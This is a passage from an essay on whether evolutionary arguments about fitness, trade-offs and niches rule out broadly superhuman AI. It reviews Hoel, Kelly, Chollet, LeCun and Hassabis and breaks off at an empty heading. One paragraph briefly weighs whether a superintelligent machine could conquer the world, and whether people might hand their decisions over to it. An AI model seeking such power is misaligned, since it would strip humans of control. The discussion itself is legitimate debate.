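# Intelligence and biological fitness: whether evolutionary arguments limit the forms advanced AI can take

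## Fitness, landscapes and niches in evolutionary biology

No organism is the fittest in every environment. Some writers infer that no mind can be best at every problem, so advanced AI will be a collection of specialists rather than a superintelligence, a single system far more capable than humans in every domain. Whether this follows depends on why no organism is fittest everywhere, and there are several different reasons for that.

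### Fitness and the landscape

An organism's fitness is its expected success at surviving and reproducing in a given environment. A thick coat helps a fox in the Arctic but would harm it in the Sahara, so nobody can say how fit the fox is overall without deciding which environments count and how much. In *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023) describe a contest between two variants, A and B, using a number r, which is A's fitness divided by B's. If r is 2, A tends to spread at B's expense, and if r is one half, B has the same advantage over A. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) review two decades of laboratory work in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* and report that the mix of helpful and harmful effects among new mutations depends strongly on the environment in which experimenters measure it.

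In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, a map on which each location stands for one possible combination of genes. Neighbouring locations differ by a single gene replacement, and height represents fitness. According to *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008), Wright drew it because his mentor, E. M. East, feared that biologists would miss the point of the mathematics without pictures.

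A peak on the map is a design that no single small change can improve. The global peak is the highest point on the map, while a local peak need only be higher than the ground around it. Selection favours changes that raise fitness, so a population tends to climb. Wright saw that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but that higher peaks may lie across a valley. Valleys arise when two mutations are harmful separately but beneficial together, because a population that acquires them one at a time must lose fitness before it gains any.

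The fitness landscape metaphor has well-known faults. Wright estimated that a faithful map would need about 9,000 dimensions, but he drew it in two. With so many dimensions, there may be a way around a valley that looks impassable on paper, which is one reason Pigliucci calls the metaphor deeply flawed. More important for the argument about AI, each map holds for only one environment. Ties aside, the best design in that environment is the one at the map's global peak. An organism would be the best overall only if its design were at the global peak of every map.

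An organism's niche is the set of conditions and resources in which it can compete successfully. Niches can be linked to the peaks in Wright's landscape. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky came to place whole species on these peaks, according to an *Editor's Corner* column in an evolution education journal. In the version given by Frozen Evolution, each peak corresponds to a potential niche, which some species may or may not already occupy.

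Niches also vary in breadth. A specialist does well in few environments and a generalist does fairly well in many, but most organisms fall between these extremes. The ecologist Richard Levins proposed measuring breadth as 1/Σp², where p is the share of a species found in each habitat or, in a study over time, in each collection. A species spread evenly over N habitats scores N, and one confined to a single habitat scores 1. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he applied the measure to ten kinds of Puerto Rican fruit fly across 21 collections made during 1962. The scores ranged from 4.2 for *Drosophila repleta* to 15.7 for *Drosophila latifasciaeformis*, out of a possible 21.

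### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

There is a trade-off between two abilities when having more of one means having less of the other, given a fixed amount of some resource such as energy, body mass or time. If a gram of tissue can be muscle or fat but not both, then an animal of a given body mass can be stronger only by carrying less fat to survive a famine.

The Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of designs that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Some improvements require no such loss even when a frontier exists, though people sometimes speak as if every improvement did. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) uses a model of tadpoles that shows why some do not.

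The tadpoles live in ponds that dry up sooner in dry years than in wet ones. A tadpole that waits longer before turning into a frog becomes a larger and fitter frog, but it dies if the pond dries first. With the model's assumed drying times, waiting longer raises expected fitness in both kinds of year until day 32. Between day 32 and day 48, waiting longer helps in wet years and hurts in dry ones, so these days form the Pareto frontier for a single tadpole. A tadpole that changes at day 25 is inside the frontier, and a lineage of such tadpoles could improve in both wet and dry years by waiting another week.

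The numbers are assumed rather than measured in frogs, but the logic is general. A trade-off constrains only designs that have already reached the frontier. Proving that a frontier exists does not show how far any actual organism is from it, and biologists have to measure case by case how steep the trade-off is along it.

### Four reasons why there is no best organism

With these terms in hand, the claim that biology has no single best organism comes apart into four:

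1. Environments differ, so a design that leads in one may trail in another.
2. Abilities trade off, so a design cannot have all of them at full strength.
3. The best design depends on what competitors do.
4. Selection can stop at a local peak and never reach a better design.

Writers tend to run these together, though they do very different work.

Varied environments do not by themselves rule out a universally best organism. An organism that could outdo every rival in ice, desert and deep sea would be the best however varied the world was. If anything rules out such an organism, it is trade-offs, since the features that help in ice reduce success in the desert. Trade-offs alone are not enough either, because in a single unchanging environment selection can settle on whichever compromise works best there.

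Competition can also prevent any one design from being the best, even in a single unchanging place. For example, a hundred birds might live on an island that yields 60 portions of seed and 40 portions of insects a day. If 90 of the birds have beaks for seed, each of them gets two-thirds of a portion, while the ten insect-eaters get four portions each. If only 20 eat seed, they get three portions each and the 80 insect-eaters get half a portion. Each beak is an advantage when it is rare and a disadvantage when it is common, so the population settles at 60 seed-eaters and 40 insect-eaters, where every bird gets one portion. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. On Wright's map, it means that the height of a spot falls as more of the population occupies it.

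When selection stalls on a low local peak, a better organism is possible but evolution's search has failed to find it. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* describes how the peak a population reaches can depend on where it started and which mutations arose first. Wright hoped that if a species broke up into small local populations, some would drift off their peak by chance and one might land on the slope of a higher one. Pigliucci notes that more than seventy years later, biologists had still not settled how likely this is.

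Local peaks may also obstruct evolution less than the two-dimensional picture suggests. Papkou and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, used genome editing to make more than 260,000 variants of a bacterial enzyme and measured the fitness of each in the presence of an antibiotic that targets the enzyme. They found 514 peaks, but evolving populations could reach the highest ones by many paths along which fitness rose at every step. The variants differed only within a stretch of nine DNA letters, so this is a very small landscape, and larger ones may behave differently. But Li and colleagues list the same combination of many peaks and broad access to the high ones among the general lessons of recent experiments.

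A change of environment can also free a population that is stuck. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports on self-copying computer programs that evolved under rules penalising one logical function. These programs did better under the original rules, which had no such penalty, than programs that had evolved under the original rules throughout. One explanation in the paper is that the penalty removed a valley that had blocked the way to a higher peak.

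Anyone who applies the argument to AI therefore has to check each of the four reasons separately. Evidence that training a model on one skill damages another would be relevant to trade-offs, but not to whether the market rewards a system for differing from its rivals. If AI developers turned out to be stuck on a local peak, that would be a limit of their methods and would give no reason to think a better system is impossible.

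### A worked example: cold and heat

A small example shows how much the outcome of selection depends on the fitness values. Generations alternate between cold and heat. A cold specialist has fitness 1.0 in cold and 0.4 in heat, and a heat specialist has the reverse. These values are relative, so doubling them all would not change which type wins.

Because each generation grows out of the one before, fitness multiplies over time. After one cold and one hot generation, the cold specialist's population has changed by a factor of 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4. The equivalent constant rate per generation is the geometric mean, which is the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. Bad generations lower the geometric mean more than they lower the ordinary average, which here is 0.7.

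A generalist with fitness 0.8 in both conditions has a geometric mean of 0.8, which is higher than either specialist's. If all three start in equal numbers, it outnumbers each specialist by about ten to one after ten generations. A generalist with fitness 0.6 in both conditions loses, and after ten generations there are about 1.7 of each specialist for every generalist. Both generalists are less fit than each specialist is in its better condition, but the second gives up more fitness for its breadth.

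The last column of the table covers a different case, in which half of every generation lives in cold places and half in hot ones. The good and bad results then average out within each generation, so the ordinary mean applies.

| Design | Cold | Heat | Generations alternate | Half of each generation in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold specialist | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Heat specialist | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
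| Good generalist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Poor generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lineage producing half of each specialist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A generalist with 0.65 in both conditions would beat the specialists in the first case and lose to them in the second, although the organisms have not changed. How often each condition occurs also matters. If heat comes in only one generation in ten, the cold specialist's geometric mean rises to about 0.91 and it beats even the good generalist.

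The bottom row shows a third way to cope, which biologists call bet-hedging. A single genotype can produce both kinds of specialist at random, and an even mix scores 0.7 in every generation. Both kinds have to come from one genotype, because if each specialist produces only its own kind, each lineage still shrinks in its bad years, and the two together grow at 0.63, no faster than either alone. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues make this correction to the older theory, which had treated any mixed population as a possible adaptation.

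Levins derived the general result by plotting every available design on a graph whose axes are fitness in each of two environments. He called the collection of points the fitness set. If the edge of the set bulges outward, intermediate designs do fairly well in both environments, and selection favours one of them. The trade-off is then weak, as with the good generalist, which lies outside the straight line between the two specialists. If the edge curves inward, the trade-off is strong and intermediate designs do poorly, like the generalist at 0.6. What selection favours then depends on how the environment varies. Fine-grained variation in space favours specialists in the more common habitat, while change over time favours a mix of types. The bet-hedging lineage scores 0.7 because that is the halfway point on the line between the specialists.

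Levins reached similar conclusions from three models with different simplifications, and took the agreement as a reason to trust those conclusions ("our truth is the intersection of independent lies"). One of the models gives each population a fixed total C of fitness to spread over all environments, so tolerating one more condition always lowers fitness elsewhere. When conditions change over time, the best policy is to spread C in proportion to how often each environment occurs. Levins assumed the fixed total, so the model shows what follows from a trade-off but cannot be evidence that one exists. A population with a larger C could do better in every environment at once.

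### Two meanings of "intelligence"

People who argue over whether AI can be more intelligent than humans "in general" often mean different things by the word. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who doubts that superintelligence is possible, compares two meanings in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective that he first wrote in 2017.

Intelligence can mean a score over many tasks. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalised this idea by adding up an agent's performance on all possible problems, giving simpler problems more weight. This score ranks any two agents, even if they are good at different things. Hoel points out that humans would rank rather low, since most possible problems resemble picking out two pixels of the same colour on a television screen.

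Hoel prefers the other meaning, in which intelligence is how well a mind fits a particular set of problems, much as fitness is how well an organism fits its surroundings. Under this meaning, a claim that one mind is more intelligent than another is incomplete unless it specifies the problems.

We could rank cold specialists and generalists overall only after fixing how often cold and heat occur. A score over many tasks likewise requires deciding how much each task counts, so people who disagree about the weights can disagree about who is smarter even when they agree on every individual result. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights, though. A system that beat every human at law, chemistry and chess would be ahead on those three however they were weighted, and someone who thinks of intelligence as fit to a niche could accept this.

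## The case that no single intelligence can be best, as no single organism is

Hoel prefers to think of intelligence as fit to a particular set of problems, and he believes that if this is right, superintelligence is impossible. He calls the opposing view "deistic" because it ranks everything on one scale, with rocks at the bottom and a nearly omniscient machine at the top. Without such a scale there is no top to reach, and he expects a great variety of specialised AIs. Several other writers have made similar arguments, though they disagree about how much the argument rules out.

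### Hoel's argument

Hoel's 2017 essay moves between analogy, mathematics and examples. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. One can define a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the species that is now fittest there. Nothing could produce it, because what raises fitness in one environment tends to lower it in others.
2. Intelligence stands to problems as fitness stands to environments.
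3. So whatever makes a mind better at some problems makes it worse at others, and nobody can build a mind that is best at all of them.
4. A mind that did fairly well at everything would lose each task to specialists, which give up other abilities to excel at one.
5. AI will therefore branch into many kinds of specialised mind, as life branched into many species.

Hoel compares the result to the "tangled bank" of plants, birds, insects and worms that Darwin describes at the end of *On the Origin of Species*. In Hoel's version, one AI flies planes and another filters spam.

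The superorganism example is persuasive because of its details. The organism would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives drying and freezing), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Some of these demands plainly conflict, and no clever design would remove the conflict. A bacterium multiplies quickly because there is so little of it to copy, while an animal big enough to kill a seal has trillions of cells.

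Hoel gives a matching list for minds. A single mind would have to play perfect Go, spot two pixels of the same colour on a noisy television screen, move with agility, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination. It is much less obvious which of these abilities conflict. Go and factoring both use computing time, so a machine on a fixed budget can't do both at full strength at the same moment. But there is no obvious reason why learning to factor numbers should make it a worse storyteller, and the argument needs such a reason to extend from fitness to intelligence.

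Hoel cites the great difficulty engineers have had getting a neural network that learned one task to do well at another. Julian Togelius, who designs AIs that play computer games, compared game-playing programs and found that none did well across all the games, even though the games were fairly similar. Hoel concedes that these were simple programs and not attempts at superintelligence, so they show little more than that breadth was hard to get with those methods. He also draws on his doctoral work, which looked for mathematical ways to tell when a system breaks down into subsystems. He says large integrated systems are hard to make, and harder still if they must do several jobs.

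He also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which are proofs about performance averaged over all possible problems. But he doesn't rest his case on them, because they ignore how likely each problem is. Instead he proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that is supposed to hold across evolution, learning and engineering. This protects him from objections to the theorems but leaves him without a proof, so his case depends on how common and how steep the trade-offs between mental abilities are. Even for organisms he hedges, writing that a helpful mutation "will often, perhaps always" lower fitness in other environments. The difference between often and always matters, because if some improvements have no downside elsewhere, a long enough search can accumulate them.

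### What Hoel later allowed

The superorganism has to beat the best specialist in every environment on Earth. A species can displace another without meeting that standard. Grey squirrels replaced red squirrels across most of England, though they could not survive at a deep-sea vent. An AI could likewise outdo people at everything people do and still be very bad at matching pixels.

Hoel has partly accepted this. In a note added to the 2017 essay, he grants that individual agents can now do very well across multiple tasks without switching between separate modules, as he had assumed they would need to. He also expects to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. He stands by his principle and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but the concession weakens his case somewhat, because the difficulty of getting one network to do several tasks was among his main pieces of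 evidence.

In his second essay, *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Hoel restates the tangled bank and says that intelligence is "very similar to fitness". He then considers what he calls a more nuanced view, that someone might build a machine more intelligent than humans in precisely the domains humans are good at, much as one organism outcompetes another for the same niche. He doubts that this will happen soon, but he has no evolutionary argument against it. He then supposes that somebody has built a machine 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people tackle.

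His argument then turns to power. A superintelligence that starts a chess game with only its king and pawns will lose to an ordinary player. In the strategy video game StarCraft, he thinks, delaying it by 30 seconds at the start would probably let great human players beat it consistently. A lone machine that set out to conquer the world would start with almost nothing against all of humanity's armies and resources, and it could not even predict next week's weather. One reader replied under the essay that people might hand their decisions over to such a machine, in which case it would not start from nothing. This disagreement is about what a superhuman machine could achieve, and Hoel is no longer arguing that one cannot exist.

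### Three conclusions that people run together

The comparison with fitness can support at least three different claims about AI:

- **No universal system is possible.** A universal system would be the best, or nearly the best, at every possible problem.
- **No broadly superhuman system is possible.** A broadly superhuman system would outperform humans at everything humans do, without having to be the best possible at any of it.
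- **Specialists will outcompete generalists.** People will build and use AIs for particular jobs in preference to one AI for all of them.

The invented scores in the table show how these can differ. Suppose every AI listed costs the same to run, and no better designs exist at that cost.

| | Law | Chess | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each field | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All-round AI | 80 | 80 | 80 |
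| Law AI | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Chess AI | 30 | 95 | 30 |
| Chemistry AI | 30 | 30 | 95 |

The trade-off in the table is steep, since each specialist scores 15 points higher than the all-round AI in its own field and 50 points lower in each of the others. Nothing in the table is best at everything, so there is no universal system, but the all-round AI still outscores the best human in every column. Steps 1 to 3 of Hoel's argument could therefore all be correct in such a world, and a broadly superhuman system would still exist.

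Whether specialists outcompete the all-round AI depends on facts that aren't in the table. Someone who only wants to win at chess should use the chess AI, but someone with a patent dispute over a new drug needs law and chemistry together, and might prefer one system that is good at both to dividing the work between two. Even if customers always chose specialists, the all-round AI would still be possible, and somebody might build it.

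### Kelly's five claims

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, defended all three conclusions in 2017, shortly before Hoel wrote. Hoel thought that most of Kelly's points followed from an evolutionary view of intelligence that Kelly had not spelled out. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which appeared on his blog, Kelly makes five claims:

1. Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.
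2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress needs.

Kelly supports the claim about dimensions with a comparison to evolution. Every species alive today has come through some three billion years of successful reproduction, so cockroaches are as highly evolved as humans, and the old picture of species on a ladder with humans at the top is wrong. He thinks a ladder of minds is equally mistaken. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns.

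This is a good reason to distrust charts that run from mouse to Einstein to machine. But one mind could still be ahead of another, since a mind that led on every dimension would be ahead however the dimensions were weighted. Kelly evidently sees this, because he separately predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that after 200 years of building machines, people have devices that can outrun, outlift and outcut any human, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything he or she does. That is a fair description of what people have built so far, but it is hard to know what to infer from it, since nobody may ever have had a good enough reason to pay for a machine that combines such different abilities.

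Kelly's claim that there are no general-purpose minds rests on trade-offs. He compares a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things passably and none very well, and says that a mind built to do everything can't match specialised agents at their own jobs. If he is right, the same limit applies to human minds, which also do many things passably. But it gives no reason to think that the human brain is the best general tool anyone could make.

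The claim that intelligence has limits would matter more if those limits were close to human intelligence. Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum, but he offers none that they are. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, made a similar conjecture in a series of posts in March 2026. He thinks of intelligence as the efficiency of a conversion, which has an upper bound, so increasing it brings diminishing returns, like making a ball rounder. He accepted that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and unlimited working memory, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

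Kelly's remaining claims concern other questions. He suspects that very human-like thought requires human-like tissue, because a silicon machine could imitate a brain exactly only if it had unlimited time and memory. If so, AIs will think differently from us, which he considers their main asset, but they could still get better results than we do. He points out that experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the scientist is. This limits how fast a superhuman AI could cure cancer, but not whether one could exist. Kelly ends by predicting hundreds of new "species of thinking", none of them general-purpose, and admits he could be wrong about all of it.

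The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since made the point about dimensions more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. For them, a system's general intelligence depends on how many different goals it can reach by using information, and in how many settings. Any single score for it would vary with how someone sorted and weighted the tasks, so one formula might give a system 3.56 and an equally plausible one a very different score. They also point out that forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence presuppose a single score that can be plotted over time.

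Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and worse than humans in others, with occasional errors that few people would make. If its pattern of strengths is unfamiliar, they argue, a system may fail at something that looks easy and still have outstanding general intelligence, just as it may get a high IQ score and still lack broad abilities. Their position therefore undermines both the idea of a single scale of intelligence and some of the evidence that sceptics use to dismiss AI.

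*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a more radical view, "intelligence pluralism", according to which different minds run on processes with no common measure, each intelligible only in the setting where it evolved. For a pluralist, a desert ant's navigation system and a physicist's mind are different in kind, so comparing how intelligent they are is either impossible or pointless. But a sceptic who accepts this can no longer say that no machine can be more intelligent than a human, since that too is a comparison. People could still ask which system wins more chess games or predicts more protein shapes, and those are the comparisons that matter for jobs and safety.

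### How general are humans?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it has had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. A chess program that has memorised millions of positions may have great skill but very little intelligence in this sense. Because the definition depends on the scope of tasks, it makes no sense to ask how intelligent something is without specifying which tasks.

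Chollet compares intelligence to athletic fitness, not biological fitness. If researchers tested people on running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would correlate, because fit people tend to do well at all of them. The researchers could extract a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across the tests. That factor would not mean that a very fit person could handle any physical task, since humans cannot survive unaided on Venus or in most of the ocean. Chollet thinks the general factor in IQ tests is also real, but that it covers only tasks humans can do, because those are the only tasks test designers include.

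Chollet gives evidence that human thinking is specialised. People can quickly find a nearly shortest route through all of a small number of points on a flat map. If asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest point. People are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. His explanation is that people solve such problems with brain mechanisms that evolved for finding their way on the ground.

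Part of the comparison is less helpful to the sceptics. Human bodies evolved for something like running on the African savanna, yet people climb Everest, play basketball, and learn linear algebra with minds that evolved without it. Chollet finds this breadth remarkable and attributes it to selection for adaptability. If selection in a few environments can produce abilities that work in so many others, the trade-offs cannot have been as severe as the superorganism example would imply.

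Chollet concludes that universal intelligence is an unsound goal for AI, and that researchers should aim at the tasks humans care about. But he sees no reason in principle why human cognitive efficiency should be an upper bound, and he says people may build systems that learn more efficiently than humans or handle a wider range of tasks.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, takes a position between Chollet's and Kelly's. In an interview soon after DeepMind released Gato, a 2022 model trained on many different tasks, he said that mathematics rules out an AI that is good at every possible task, but that the proof includes bizarre tasks nobody needs an AI to do. For the tasks people do want done, he said he had no proof, only intuition. Humans show that human-level breadth is possible, and he would not rule out something more general. But a system has to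 favor some tasks over others, and he doubted that a single one would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about your grandmother's visit.

Practical experience with training persuaded Richards. Large language models transferred impressively to other language tasks, but he had seen no convincing case of transfer to arbitrary tasks, and he read Gato's results as showing that training within a domain still helped more than training across all domains. This evidence is about particular models and can go out of date. Richards expected separate systems for conversation and scientific discovery, but the models behind ordinary chatbots have since begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

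### Goldfeder, LeCun and the case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, make the most detailed recent case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want the field to stop aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do everything a human can do, because they think this goal rests on the illusion that humans are general.

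They distinguish two reasons why people think otherwise. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, recognise objects and reason abstractly. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that survival required these skills, and that they feel general to us because we have them. The second is that humans can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues reply with the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Computers beat him easily, and writing a program that can do so is no longer especially hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, that humans are bad at chess, and that we overlook this because we compare him with other people.

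The example proves that human ability is far below the ceiling in at least one domain, which counts against Kelly's suggestion that we might be at the maximum. It is weaker evidence that humans are not general, because a generalist would be expected to lose to a specialist at the specialist's own task. In the cold-and-heat example, the good generalist was less fit than each specialist in that specialist's favoured condition, but it still did well in both conditions.

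Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, they say, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is surely true, but nobody will ever want most of the other problems solved.

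Goldfeder and colleagues begin the section of their paper headed "Why Specialization Wins" with ecology. Organisms have limited resources, and doing better in one niche often means doing worse in another, so selection tends to favour designs that fit local conditions closely. A generalist has traits for various environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same process in markets, where competition eliminates firms that perform too poorly. They expect it among AI models too, because users will pass over a model that is too expensive or too inaccurate for their purposes and choose one that suits them better.

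This summary of evolution is one-sided, since weak trade-offs can favour generalists, as they do in Levins's models. One would have to measure the trade-offs in AI to know whether they are weak enough to favour generalists too.

Their argument from finite energy has a similar gap. Suppose a system has a budget of energy E and divides it equally among n tasks. Each task gets E/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a system that attempts infinitely many tasks will be useless at all of them. Like Levins's fixed total C, this argument assumes that effort spent on one task contributes nothing to any other. But a student who learns algebra once can use it in physics, economics and engineering without learning it again for each subject. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but stress that it can also hurt, which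 researchers call negative transfer.

A further argument comes from computer science. In the worst case, the work needed to find a plan grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer can solve large problems in a practical amount of time. An agent that only has to plan in a restricted setting can exploit regularities in that setting and avoid the worst cases. This counts against a planner for arbitrary environments, but much less against one that plans across all the situations humans face, since human brains already do that, imperfectly, with finite resources.

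Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry. They cite AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, as an example of what concentrating on one domain can achieve, and they predict that a system that did both jobs would not match a specialist at proteins. But they make an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each question to a different part of itself, as some large language models already do. A company could therefore put a protein specialist and a laundry specialist inside one product, with a component that chooses between them, and its customers would have one system that did both jobs superbly. With this exception, the prediction concerns how engineers will organise a capable AI internally and no longer limits what a single AI can do.

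Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They leave open what counts as useful. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. To build one, they favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world works. They also want researchers to try many designs, because they suspect that today's language models are only a local optimum.

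So these critics of generality expect superhuman machines, but they think it is infeasible to build a system that performs a broad range of tasks at or above human level without further learning. In practice, the difference between such a system and one that learns tasks as needed depends on how fast the second one learns. A system that needs ten years to adapt to each new profession is effectively a specialist, but if it needs only an afternoon, an employer would have trouble telling it apart from a system that could already do everything. One difference might remain, because a system that learns law in the afternoon could lose the chemistry it learned that morning. Goldfeder and colleagues don't require it to master all human tasks at once.

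### Specialising without any impossibility

Specialised AI systems could prevail even if a broadly superhuman system were possible. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that large-scale deployment favours them when energy, time and money are limited. It proposes "domain-specific superintelligence", in which small expert models run close to their users and each task activates only the expertise it requires. A hospital's agent, for example, might arrange an appointment by dealing directly with an insurer's agent and a scheduling agent on the patient's phone. The proposal leaves room for research on general intelligence. Its argument depends on the cost of running large models rather than on any limit to intelligence itself, so it would weaken if that cost fell.

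*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that variety among AI agents helps discovery. If every agent answers to one cautious manager, the manager may suppress a wild hypothesis before anyone can develop it. In a looser ecosystem, some agents can take large risks. Most of them will fail, but the others can carry on. This resembles bet-hedging, where a lineage does better over time by producing several types instead of one. The argument also applies to generalists of equal ability, as long as they pursue different hunches.

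### Who holds which conclusion

| | No universal system | No broadly superhuman system | Specialists will outcompete generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel, 2017 essay and later note | Yes | Rules out superintelligence, but expects human-equivalent AI | Yes |
| Hoel, *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* | Yes | Assumes the opposite for the sake of argument | Yes |
| Kelly, The Technium | Yes | Yes, but says he could be wrong | Yes |
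| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Yes | Not claimed; they expect uneven abilities | No position |
| Chollet, *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Yes | No | No position |
| Richards | Yes | Doubts that one system will do all that people want | Expects separate systems for separate domains |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Yes | Only for systems that do no further learning | Yes |
| *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* | No position | No position | Yes, because of cost |
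| *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* | No position | Doubts that a single transformer, the design behind today's language models, can match the full range of human discovery | Favours groups of diverse agents |

Nearly everyone discussed here denies that a universal system is possible, and few people who worry about superintelligence need to disagree. The claim in the middle column matters most to them, and it has little support. Only Kelly plainly predicts that no single system will outperform humans at everything they do, and his main grounds are the history of industrial machines and an engineering maxim that also applies to human brains. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that this prediction does not follow, because the trade-offs that constrain human cognition do not limit artificial minds.

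## The case that one system can outperform humans at everything humans do

Many people who expect superhuman AI accept most of the biology behind Hoel's argument and agree that no mind could be best at every possible problem. But they don't think it follows that humans will remain better than AI at anything.

### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis drew his distinction between general and universal intelligence in a public exchange with LeCun in December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

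Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. They define general intelligence, in the sense Hassabis seems to intend, as the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. A system could have general intelligence and still be very bad at most tasks because it hasn't learned them yet.

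Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but his claim was about what the architecture could learn in principle. He thinks human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, and it can carry out any computation if it has unlimited time and memory.

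Goldfeder and colleagues replied that brains have limited time and memory. Within those limits, humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule might use the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions to give a verdict of yes or no. There are about a quadrillion possible sets of answers, and an arbitrary rule may treat each one differently, so writing it down takes about 140 terabytes. Nobody could learn such a rule, and each extra question doubles its length.

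So LeCun is right that most problems are beyond us. But nearly all the rules in this example are beyond us because they have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, and it is hard to think of a job or a science that depends on learning such a rule. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun makes the related observation that almost everything will count as random, whatever measure of complexity one picks. The problems humans can solve could therefore be a tiny share of all possible problems and still include most of those worth solving.

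Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't prove much either. Cheap laptops were also approximate Turing machines long before they could hold a conversation. What a system could learn with unlimited time tells us little about what it will learn in a year. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes an ideal general predictor that can compete with every computable learner, but no computer can run it, and it may lag far behind a specialist that starts with relevant background information.

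What people have done with limited brains is better evidence for Hassabis's view. LeCun says we play chess poorly because we lack the memory and speed to explore enough lines of play. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These achievements are evidence of breadth under real limits on time and memory, which is what LeCun's side had asked for.

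Thousands of specialists with libraries and factories built the 747, and none of them could have done it alone, so it is not quite evidence about a single brain. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence much as Hassabis does and treats humans as the only known example, but adds that this intelligence has "collective preconditions", such as institutions and ways of passing on knowledge. The human brain therefore deserves somewhat less credit, but this gives little support to doubts that a machine could do as well, because an AI can use the libraries too.

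Despite their heated dispute, LeCun and Hassabis hardly disagree about whether a machine can match people. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines will someday be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. "So it's the word general that I just don't agree with," he said. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same objection in their review of AGI definitions. They reject some definitions as infeasible, but they fault Hassabis's, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do, because it is called general but covers only human tasks.

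The remaining disagreement is about methods and dates. Fortune (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, while The Decoder reports that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years. Neither prediction depends on whether intelligence is like biological fitness.

### The frontier argument

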